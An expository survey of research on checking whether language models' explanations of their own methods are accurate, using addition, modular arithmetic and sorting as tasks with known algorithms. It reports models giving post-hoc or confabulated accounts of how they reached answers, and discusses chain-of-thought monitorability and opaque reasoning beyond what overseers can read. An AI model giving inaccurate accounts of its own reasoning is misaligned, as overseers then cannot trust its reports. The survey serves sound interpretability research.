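# Using tasks with known algorithms to check how language models explain themselves

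## What is compared when a model explains its method

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of how or why it produced an answer. A chatbot asked how it worked out a sum, for example, will nearly always give a fluent, sensible reply. It is harder to tell whether the reply is true, because for most questions nobody knows what the model did and so the reply can't be compared with it.

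A few kinds of task are exceptions. Mathematicians and programmers long ago worked out the main procedures for addition, modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock), sorting a list and finding a way through a maze. Researchers can sometimes find out which procedure a model follows by examining its network. In other experiments, they train a model to follow a rule and then ask it to state the rule. These tasks are mostly small and artificial, but they let researchers mark the model's explanation right or wrong.

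### The answer and the explanation are separate computations

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one token, which is added to the text before the next run. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the tokens as the parts of this process that a person can read. Between tokens, the network produces only large arrays of numbers, which have no obvious meaning to a reader.

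They also estimate how much computation can happen in that gap. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations (such as adding or multiplying two numbers) in which each operation depends on the one before and no result appears as text. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum input length. These limits are ample for a short sum but tight for planning a long proof.

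Suppose a user asks a model to add the numbers from 1 to 10, the model answers 55, and the user asks how it got that. The answer took one or two forward passes. The explanation takes perhaps fifty more, all of them run on text that already contains 55. These later passes are new computations that can draw on the earlier one but don't have to. They can do so because the attention mechanism of a transformer (the standard design of language model) lets each pass use the internal activity at earlier positions in the text. Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training data contain many examples of people describing their own thinking, and that a model can learn to produce such descriptions whether or not it can examine itself.

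A chain of thought is different because the model writes it before the answer. Its tokens are part of the input to the passes that produce the answer, so they can affect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that if a problem needs more serial steps than one pass allows, some of the computation has to go through the text. On easier problems, the text may have no effect on the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that rationalize an answer already fixed, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks the final answer can be read from a model's internal activity before the first word of reasoning appears.

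Models differ in how hard a problem must be before they need written steps, and this threshold is changing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that opaque serial depth has grown only slowly in openly available models, roughly in line with their number of layers, but that designs which pass internal states along without turning them into words could increase it greatly. Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's model Astra uses one such technique, "recurrent depth". The company's chief scientist responded, in a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote, that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is not the only factor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models that predict text better also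 reason better without written steps. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's impression that Astra can do hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

### Two routes to 55

A correct answer is poor evidence of the method used to reach it. For example, one way to add the numbers from 1 to 10 is term by term, with the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, 45 and 55. Another is to multiply 10 by 11 and halve the result, 110, which also gives 55. The second method works because writing the numbers forwards above the same numbers backwards makes ten columns that each add up to 11, and these columns count every number twice. For a sum from 1 to n, the formula is n(n + 1)/2.

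The two methods give the same sum for every n. For n = 100, both give 5,050. An observer therefore cannot determine which one a model uses from correct answers alone, however many there are. A model might also use neither and recall a familiar answer, such as 55 for n = 10.

Mistakes are more informative. A model that adds term by term and skips the 7 gets 48, which the formula would give only after a much stranger error. A model that uses the formula and forgets to halve gets 110. Some wrong answers fit both methods: stopping the addition at 9 gives 45, and so does using 9 instead of 11 in the formula. An experimenter therefore has to work out in advance which errors each method would produce. Adding every number up to 1,000 takes 999 additions, any of which can go wrong, while the formula still needs only one multiplication and one halving. A model whose accuracy falls steadily as n grows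 is therefore also probably not using the formula.

Partial results would show more directly which route the model used, because 36 belongs to the first route and 110 to the second. If the model writes out its steps, anyone can look for these numbers. But asking for steps may change the method, in which case the written steps don't show how the model does the sum when it answers at once. When it answers at once, any partial results are inside the network.

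### Probes and interventions

To look for these intermediate values, researchers record the network's internal activity on many sums of different lengths and train a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity from that activity. Suppose the probe can read n(n + 1), giving 110 whenever the question is about the numbers from 1 to 10. This doesn't show that the model uses the formula, because the network might compute 110 as a by-product and never use it again. The probe might also be doing the arithmetic itself, since the question contains the 10 and a flexible enough classifier can learn to compute 110 from it.

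An intervention changes the model's internal activity, or what the model can attend to, to see what the output depends on. Here a researcher could overwrite the pattern for 110 with the pattern for 132, which is 11 times 12, without changing the question. If the answer changes from 55 to 66, it depends on that quantity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* first decodes the answer from the activity, then tests whether the direction the probe found has any causal role.

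An intervention that has an effect is better evidence than one that changes nothing, because a lack of effect can have several explanations. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a method that removes a reasoning step from a model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning may have played no part. But the method may also have failed to remove the step, or the model may have had several valid paths to the same answer and lost only one.

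### What counts as the truth about a method

Researchers have three kinds of ground truth to set an explanation against, and they differ a good deal in what a match is worth.

The best thing to compare a model's explanation with is a recovered method, meaning the procedure the model uses, as found by analysing its internals. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* gives an example. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February, all in one forward pass. A person might instead count forward or picture the months in a circle. A researcher who knows the model's method can mark the explanation "I added 6 to 8" as right and "I counted on from September" as wrong. However, recovering a method is laborious, and the result is a simplified account of a large network, which may leave something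 out.

The next case is an instilled rule, which the experimenters choose and teach through examples without stating it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, train models to choose on behalf of invented characters. One character, who is shopping for washing machines, has a hidden weight for each of five attributes, including noise and price. The weights are random, so common sense is no help in guessing them. In a separate conversation, where the model can't see its earlier choices, they ask it how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100.

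This yields the weights the experimenters chose, the weights that best fit the model's actual choices, and the weights the model reports. The test of the model's explanation is whether the last two match. A model that learned the wrong weights and reports them has described itself correctly, so the experimenters' weights serve only to check whether the training worked. Training a model on a known rule therefore lets experimenters judge whether its explanation fits what it does, but doesn't show how the network does it.

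The weakest basis for comparison is a reference solution, meaning the correct answer to the task or a standard procedure for it. Comparing an explanation with a reference solution can show that it describes a method that would work, or that each written step is valid. It can't show that the model used the method, because a task can have a known algorithm that the model doesn't follow. Baeumel and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Lookahead Limitation* that school addition works from right to left, carrying along the way, while a language model writes from left to right. In 347 + 653, the leading 1 of the answer, 1,000, depends on a carry that starts in the last column, and the model has to write that 1 first. The model could work through all the carries in a single pass, but an explanation that matches the textbook method is no evidence that it does.

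Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, draw a related distinction by type of evidence. White-box ground truth comes from a model's weights and internal activity, and black-box ground truth comes from its outputs over a wide range of inputs. A recovered method is white-box ground truth. Their own study uses black-box ground truth. They get models to sort strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains "lizard", and include inputs designed to cause errors if a model has learned only roughly the right rule. They concede that even a perfect score would not prove that a model follows the rule. It might follow "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appears in no test. This problem is milder than the one with the sum to 10, because a string containing "zyrpluk" but not "lizard"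 would distinguish the two rules, while no input would distinguish the two ways of adding.

Black-box evidence can also test explanations without any known rule. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions. They have a second model make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculate

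(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy goes from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.2. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on matters such as heart disease and income, the scores ran from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answer. This is decent evidence that self-explanations carry information about which factors sway a decision. About procedure the measure has little to offer. An observer who learns that a model "added the terms" and one who learns that it "used the formula" will both predict 5,050 for the sum to 100.

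### Accurate and grounded

A model that uses the formula may correctly explain that it did, but this doesn't show why it gave that explanation. Atkinson and colleagues and Lindsey both separate two properties of explanations. An explanation is accurate if its content matches the method the model used. It is grounded if the process it describes caused it, so that a different process would have led to a different explanation. Much of the literature uses "faithful" for either property or both, and Mayne and colleagues use it for their predictive score, so readers need each author's definition to know what the word means.

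An explanation can be accurate but ungrounded. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model may write it only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a model could name the formula as its method because textbooks use it, and would have given the same explanation if it had added the terms one by one. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator". Its explanation will be marked correct on any task where it does use the textbook method.

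In the reverse case, a model's internal state causes its report, but the report describes that state incorrectly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) insert the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and ask whether it notices anything. Large open models can detect that something is amiss even when they can't reliably identify the concept, and they tend to name a common, concrete one instead. Strictly, only the part about noticing something is grounded, and the name is made up. An explanation can therefore contain both grounded and invented sentences.

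In the washing-machine experiments, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but the weights they reported were negatively correlated with the weights behind their choices. Guessing should give a correlation near zero. A consistent reversal suggests that something the model learned does affect the report, but with the wrong sign. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation and list the reversal among their open questions. Comparing reports with choices can reveal such a pattern, but finding its cause requires changing the process experimentally and checking whether the report changes too.

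## How researchers recover the method a model uses to add

Addition is the task for which researchers have come closest to a full account of a model's method. They first studied tiny networks that did only modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The method they found gave them something specific to look for in full language models, where the findings are less clear.

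### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, then worked out how it did so from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The method turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, so Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later named it the Clock algorithm.

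On a dial with 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

A network has no hand to turn, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. For that the network needs two identities from school trigonometry:

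cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the step size, 30° in the example. For 10, the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87. For 3, they are 0 and 1. Putting these into the identities gives a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which are the coordinates of the point at 30°.

To choose its output, the network gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate. The score is 1 when that angle is zero and falls as the angle widens. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the candidate 1 scores 1, while 2 and 12 are 30° away and score 0.87. Modulo 113, a step is 3.2° and the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, so a little noise would be enough to make the network choose a wrong answer.

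The network gets round this by using several dials that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. Suppose a second dial has steps of 150°. The number 10 is then at 60° (after four full turns), 3 is at 90°, and their sum is at 150°, which is again the position of 1. A few candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Dial with 30° steps | Dial with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
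| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now has 2 points, and the next-highest answers, 3 and 11, have 1 each. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five dials.

They had other evidence for this besides the circles. A sum of five cosines, one for each dial, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs of numbers and all candidate answers. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (units that each output a single number) with formulas built from sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change. The network's errors got much worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output, but its predictions improved slightly when they kept those five and deleted everything else, so the rest of what it computed did not help.

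All of this was necessary because finding the numbers laid out on a circle doesn't establish which procedure a network uses to add. Zhong and colleagues found that networks of nearly the same design, with the same kind of circle, can use a different procedure, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

### Ordinary sums in language models

Most sums in the text a language model learns from don't wrap round, so a natural way for it to add would be to lay one length after another on a number line. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a slide rule. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found such a line inside GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. The numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost perfectly along it, but their positions were too imprecise to add with. When the researchers added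 positions on the line and took the nearest number, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80% right.

In addition to the line, GPT-J has four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 27 is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on the circle of period 5, position 7 on the circle of period 10 and position 27 on the circle of period 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of the line and all four circles a generalized helix. Describing it takes nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle.

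To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the first number changed, then inserted the internal activity for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on the model's internal scale. When they instead inserted an artificial pattern calculated from the helix formula, the score rose by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary of the activity, also with nine quantities, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

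To add two numbers, a and b, GPT-J first uses attention to copy their helices to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the most important neurons, about 1% of the total, with formulas in a, b and a + b. These formulas gave about 75% of the performance that the neurons' real values gave with the rest switched off.

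They concluded that the model uses the Clock algorithm, but they did not observe it multiplying cosines and sines as the identity requires. They inferred that step from the right kind of input before it and the right kind of output after it. The conclusion is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models they tested. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B, but the helix for the sum explained less of its behaviour. They suspect that Llama also uses other methods.

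### One procedure or many rules

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had looked inside GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and come to a very different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, none of which can solve a sum by itself.

One or more neurons implement each rule. Given 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons activate when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. Each of these neurons raises the scores of many answers, but more of them raise the score of 158 than of any other number.

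About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to get its sums right. Nikankin and colleagues listed rule types by looking at the neurons' activity, and a program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The remaining accuracy fits their account, in which several unrelated rules support each answer.

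The researchers also asked why the model sometimes adds incorrectly. Sums it got wrong had, if anything, more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. Some neurons also failed to activate when they should have, which would not happen in a proper algorithm. For example, a neuron that activates when the first number is even does not activate for certain even numbers.

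The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the result is even can correctly be described as a rule about even results, as in one account, or as part of the circle of period 2, as in the other. A neuron that favours a broad range of results could similarly be reading the number line or the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues considered such periodic features a partial view of a more complex mechanism and did not deny that they exist.

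The disagreement is about whether the rules form a single method. If the neurons are parts of one calculation on circles, they should work together on any pair of numbers, however the question presents them. There is less reason to expect the rules to work on unfamiliar kinds of question if training built them up piecemeal. The figures of 75% and 91% can't settle this, because the first measures how well formulas can replace neurons, and the second is the share of neurons that fit a list of patterns people drew up after examining the neurons.

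### Six months after August

Questions that require addition without presenting it as a sum are a better test. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the source of the month example in the previous section, shows that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14. The model arranges the months in a circle internally, so the obvious guess would have been that it uses a Clock of period 12.

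They showed this by copying activity between prompts. First they located the part of the activity that carries the result, in and around layer 18. When they copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. Such copying worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. When they copied it the other way, from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. A Clock of period 12 could not have produced 14, because it represents 14 and 2 as the same point. Questions whose sums are 9 and 21 also gave different results, whereas such a Clock would have given the same result for both, since both mean September.

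The transplants from months to sums gave the expected number in just over 60% of cases, counting odd answers such as 114 instead of 14. They never made the model answer a sum with a month.

The same experiment shows that Llama sometimes adds correctly but then fails to convert the total into a month. Llama gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October, but a transplant from this question yields 30, the correct sum of 10 and 20. Of the transplants from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, 63% yielded the correct sum. If Llama explained that it had added 20 to 10 in the October question, the explanation would be accurate even though the answer was wrong.

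Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle, and each group computes one property of the sum. For 6 + 8, one group computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and a third that it ends in 4. Combined with the results from the larger circles, these properties identify the sum as 14.

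The same neurons do this for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. One of them responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and to seven months after June. This is evidence for a common procedure rather than a loose collection of rules about numerals, at least when this model adds small numbers. The procedure may still have the kind of gaps that Nikankin and colleagues described. They also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation had no role in the others, so a shared mechanism for addition doesn't imply one for arithmetic in general.

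*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further, calling the mechanism a "truly general and reliable algorithm", which would justify trusting the model on sums it has never seen. "General" is fair for the range of questions tested, but "reliable" is generous because Llama answers only 82% of month questions correctly even when the interval is a year or less. It mostly fails when the answer falls in the following year.

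Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers by moving its activity around the circles, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote. The researchers also did not examine how the model gets from 14 to February, or how it handles questions that count backwards.

### Carries

School addition depends on carrying. In 27 + 38, the units make 15, so one writes the 5 and carries the 1. The Clock has no carrying step, because the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle of period 100 independently gives the last two digits, 65. If a model that adds this way said it carried the 1, its explanation would be inaccurate.

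When GPT-J gives a wrong sum, the answer is 10 too low or 10 too high more than 70% of the time. These errors look like carries forgotten or added by mistake, but they more likely arise when the model converts the helix into an answer. Two numbers that differ by 10 occupy the same position on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the largest circle and the line. If GPT-J were forgetting carries, the answers that are 10 too low should come mainly from sums whose units add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such tendency.

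Probes can mislead in a similar way. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that by layer 19 they could detect almost perfectly whether the units, tens or hundreds of a sum produced a carry. But the total becomes readable at about the same layer, and the total and the two original numbers together determine the carries. The probes may therefore be detecting a by-product of the total rather than a step in computing it. Yan did not test this with interventions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on carries that failed, so the question remains open.

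A model that writes a long answer one digit at a time, starting from the left, can't avoid dealing with carries. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, it only has to check the tens column next to it, where 4 + 9 makes 13 and produces a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do.

According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, models use only the next column to predict a carry, and guess when that column doesn't determine whether there is one. The paper has good evidence that the next column matters. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the researchers took the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit from 347 + 482, which has a carry into the hundreds, and inserted it into 347 + 231, which doesn't. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by nearly as much. Models also did worst on sums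 whose middle digits add up to 9, where the carry depends on the ones column. Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, had the same trouble at the boundary between tokens.

The claim that models use no digits past the middle column is harder to accept, because the paper's own figures are evidence against it. Gemma-2-9B was tested on two sets of 100 sums in which the middle digits add up to 9. It got 94% right when the units produced a carry and 80% right when they didn't. A model that used nothing past the middle column couldn't distinguish the two sets. Any guessing strategy that raised its score on one would lower its score on the other, so the two scores would add up to about 100% at most. They add up to 174%, so the model must be using some information from the units.

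In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an account that allows for this. They propose that the model estimates a single continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down, rather than deciding on carries column by column. The carry potential at a column is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1.

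If the model's estimate of the potential is slightly noisy, mistakes should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when they had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compute 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their best fit, the estimate's typical error is about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would estimate a potential of 1.02 as below 1 about a third of the time, and would almost never estimate a potential of 1.5 as below 1 or above 2.

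This account also covers the sums that are hard when looking only one column ahead. The potential at the hundreds is close to 1 for both difficult types (1.02 for 147 + 255 and 0.98 for 256 + 142), but it is 1.40 for the easy 147 + 293. Both theories therefore predict trouble with the same sums. They would predict different results for sums where the middle column makes 9 and only the units vary. If the model doesn't use the units, its error rate should stay the same. If it estimates a potential, errors should become more frequent as the total of the units rises from 0 to 9, which raises the potential from 0.90 to 0.99.

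Wen and colleagues also found causal evidence by pushing the model's activity from the pattern for one carry towards the pattern for the next, which changed the digit the model wrote. States close to a threshold needed a smaller push than states far from one, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, they calculated digits from separate probe readings of the column total and the carry. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry brought accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column total reading with the true total brought it only to 90.5%, so the carry reading was evidently the less accurate of the two.

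However, these experiments focus on the model's final layer, after most of the computation has happened. They show how the model represents a carry just before it writes a digit, but little about how the earlier layers produced it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the full computation. Researchers can predict fairly well which many-digit sums a model will get wrong, but they don't yet know what procedure it uses to add them.

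### When a method counts as recovered

Researchers can find the parts of a network that do a job without knowing what each part does. Nikankin and colleagues first isolated a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their arithmetic prompts, before they knew what any single neuron contributed. To call a method recovered, researchers need a procedure precise enough to give the intermediate results for any input, and interventions showing that changing one of those results changes the answer as the procedure predicts. In the clearest example from a language model, researchers transplanted the number 14 from a question about months into a sum. The supposed procedure implies that this number exists in the middle of the computation, and the researchers extracted it and made the model output it.

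Researchers should test a supposed mechanism both by switching it off, which ruins performance if the model needs it, and by switching off everything else, which does little harm if the mechanism is nearly enough by itself. The 28 neurons in Llama pass both tests within their own layer, and the five frequencies in the small network pass them for the whole output.

A good fit is also not enough if a rival procedure would fit as well. The experimenter has to find a case where the two procedures predict different results. With the months, 9 and 21 separated ordinary addition from a Clock of period 12. If researchers hadn't taken the rival seriously, they wouldn't have looked for that case, and the circle of months that probes find in Llama would have seemed to confirm the Clock, which was the wrong theory.

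By these standards, researchers' account of the network that adds modulo 113 is the most complete, though Kantamneni and Tegmark note that nobody has isolated the exact step in which it multiplies cosines and sines. But that network has only one layer and does only one task. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers have recovered the outline of the month calculation but not all the details. The outline is enough to grade the explanations of the August question in the previous section. But a claim to have used trigonometric identities would go beyond the evidence, and so would most claims about carrying in a ten-digit sum.

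A method recovered from one model on one kind of question also may not apply to others. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists in models other than Llama 3.1 8B, and the work described here mostly concerns answers given without written steps. Researchers have to establish the method again before they can check a different model's explanation of how it added two numbers, or the same model's explanation when it writes out its working first.

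## Sorting and other tasks that several algorithms can solve

Networks trained in the same way can learn different methods for sorting, so a method recovered from one may not hold for another. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained many copies of a small transformer to sort numbers. The copies had the same design and received the same lists in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. The trained copies sorted random lists perfectly, but in two different ways.

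### One search or two

Each network receives 16 different whole numbers in random order and writes them from smallest to largest, one per forward pass. At each step it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. For example, if it just wrote 40 and the numbers left are 47, 62 and 75, it should write 47 next.

The networks have two layers, each with one attention step that gathers information from the list. In principle, one such step is enough for this task. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second step from the trained networks, nearly all of them either still sorted perfectly or got almost no lists right. They call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage.

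In a single-stage network, most of the attention goes to 47, but some goes to 62 and perhaps to 75, so the later parts of the network receive a blend of candidates. The researchers hypothesize that these parts pick the right number out of the blend.

In a two-stage network, the first attention step roughly locates the next number. The second step uses this estimate as an upper limit to narrow the choice. To test this, the researchers forced the first step to attend to a number they chose when the last number written was 250. The second step then usually selected a number between 250 and the chosen one. As they raised the chosen number, the second step's target rose too, until it levelled off at about 300. At typical spacings, the second step selects the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

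### Lists that expose the method

The two kinds of network behave differently when the numbers are close together. When a random list of K different numbers from 1 to N is sorted, the average gap between neighbours is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With numbers up to 256, that is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. Networks trained on lists of 16 therefore encounter few small gaps in training but many on longer lists.

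Two-stage networks sort these longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks fail on them. At eight times the training length, the first attention step spreads over about nine candidates in a single-stage network, compared with three in a two-stage network. Most two-stage networks can handle a gap of 1 without the second attention step, but that step matters more as the gaps widen.

Short lists can also show which method a network uses. Two-stage networks can sort a shuffled list of the numbers from 101 to 116, but single-stage networks can't, even though the list is no longer than those in training. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on 32 consecutive numbers. The two-stage networks made no mistakes, while the single-stage networks got 89% of the individual choices right. Each list was scored on 31 choices, so if the errors were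 independent, the single-stage networks would get only about 3% of the lists entirely right. A random list of 32 numbers consists of consecutive numbers about once in 10^39 tries, so no ordinary test would include one.

This test works only for certain kinds of network. Lists of 64 contain enough small gaps that single-stage networks trained on them sort consecutive numbers perfectly. Networks with two attention heads per layer (units that direct attention independently of each other) don't fail on long lists, even if they are single-stage. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, two-stage networks are the ones that do worse on long lists, because they have trouble when many numbers are close to the minimum. An examiner therefore has to work out the telltale error again for each design and task.

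### What decides which method a network learns

Small differences in the size of the initial weights can determine whether a network becomes single-stage or two-stage. When both layers started with random weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the size was raised to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when it was raised to 0.012 in the first. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first, and that if this is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second contributes. The difficulty of the task also matters. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512.

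The training data can also shape the method. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies an even simpler network, with one attention layer and two heads, that sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. When the network trained on random lists, with an average gap of 4.7, each head handled its own ranges of numbers. When training favoured lists with closer numbers, with an average gap of 2.2, one head handled the whole range and the other made small corrections by counteracting it. Removing the correcting head left accuracy unchanged. The variety of gaps also mattered. At a similar average gap, one head did almost all the sorting if the gaps were nearly uniform.

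The order of training can also matter. A network that had divided the numbers between its heads switched to the other arrangement when Urdshals and Urdshals trained it further on the closer lists. But a network that had started on the closer lists kept its arrangement when they trained it further on random ones. So knowing what data a network was last trained on isn't always enough to tell how it works.

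All of these networks are tiny, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the random seed has such an effect in larger models trained on ordinary text. But the finding is another reason to recover the method separately for each model, even when models share a design and training data.

### Adding by halves

In modular addition, changing a network's design, rather than its random seed, can also change which algorithm it learns. The Clock algorithm, described in the previous section, places two numbers on a circle and adds their angles by multiplying coordinates. The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out the sum from the midpoint's direction.

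In the earlier example of 10 + 3 on the 12-hour dial, the coordinates were 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. The point halfway between them is at 0.25 and 0.07, in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of the right answer, 1. The doubling is necessary because the halfway point gives the average of the two angles instead of their sum. It also removes an ambiguity. The average of 300° (for 10) and 90° (for 3) is 195°, which points the opposite way from 15°, but doubling either angle gives the same direction, 30°.

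The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The halfway point is close to the centre of the dial when the two numbers are far apart, and its direction is then hard to read. For numbers a and b, a candidate answer c and a step size w, the score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. This distance is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although the right answer to both is 1. For 1 + 7, the distance is zero because the numbers are opposite each other, so every candidate scores zero and the dial gives no answer. Using several dials helps here, as it does with the Clock, because numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another.

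This gives researchers several ways to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. In one, the score of the right answer depended heavily on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. Among pairs with the same difference, the score varied only 0.17 times as much as it did over all pairs. In the other network, it varied 0.85 times as much.

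Zhong and colleagues also calculated how the score would respond to a slight change in the internal representation of each number. The Pizza uses only the average of the two representations, so changing either should have the same effect. The Clock multiplies them together, so the effects should generally differ. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the suspected Pizza network and 33% in the suspected Clock network. Near-perfect similarity is good evidence against the Clock but doesn't prove that a network uses the Pizza, so they rely on the difference test for that.

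A third test removed all but one of the dials. The Pizza network then got only 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely when the numbers differed by certain amounts. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three dials, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%.

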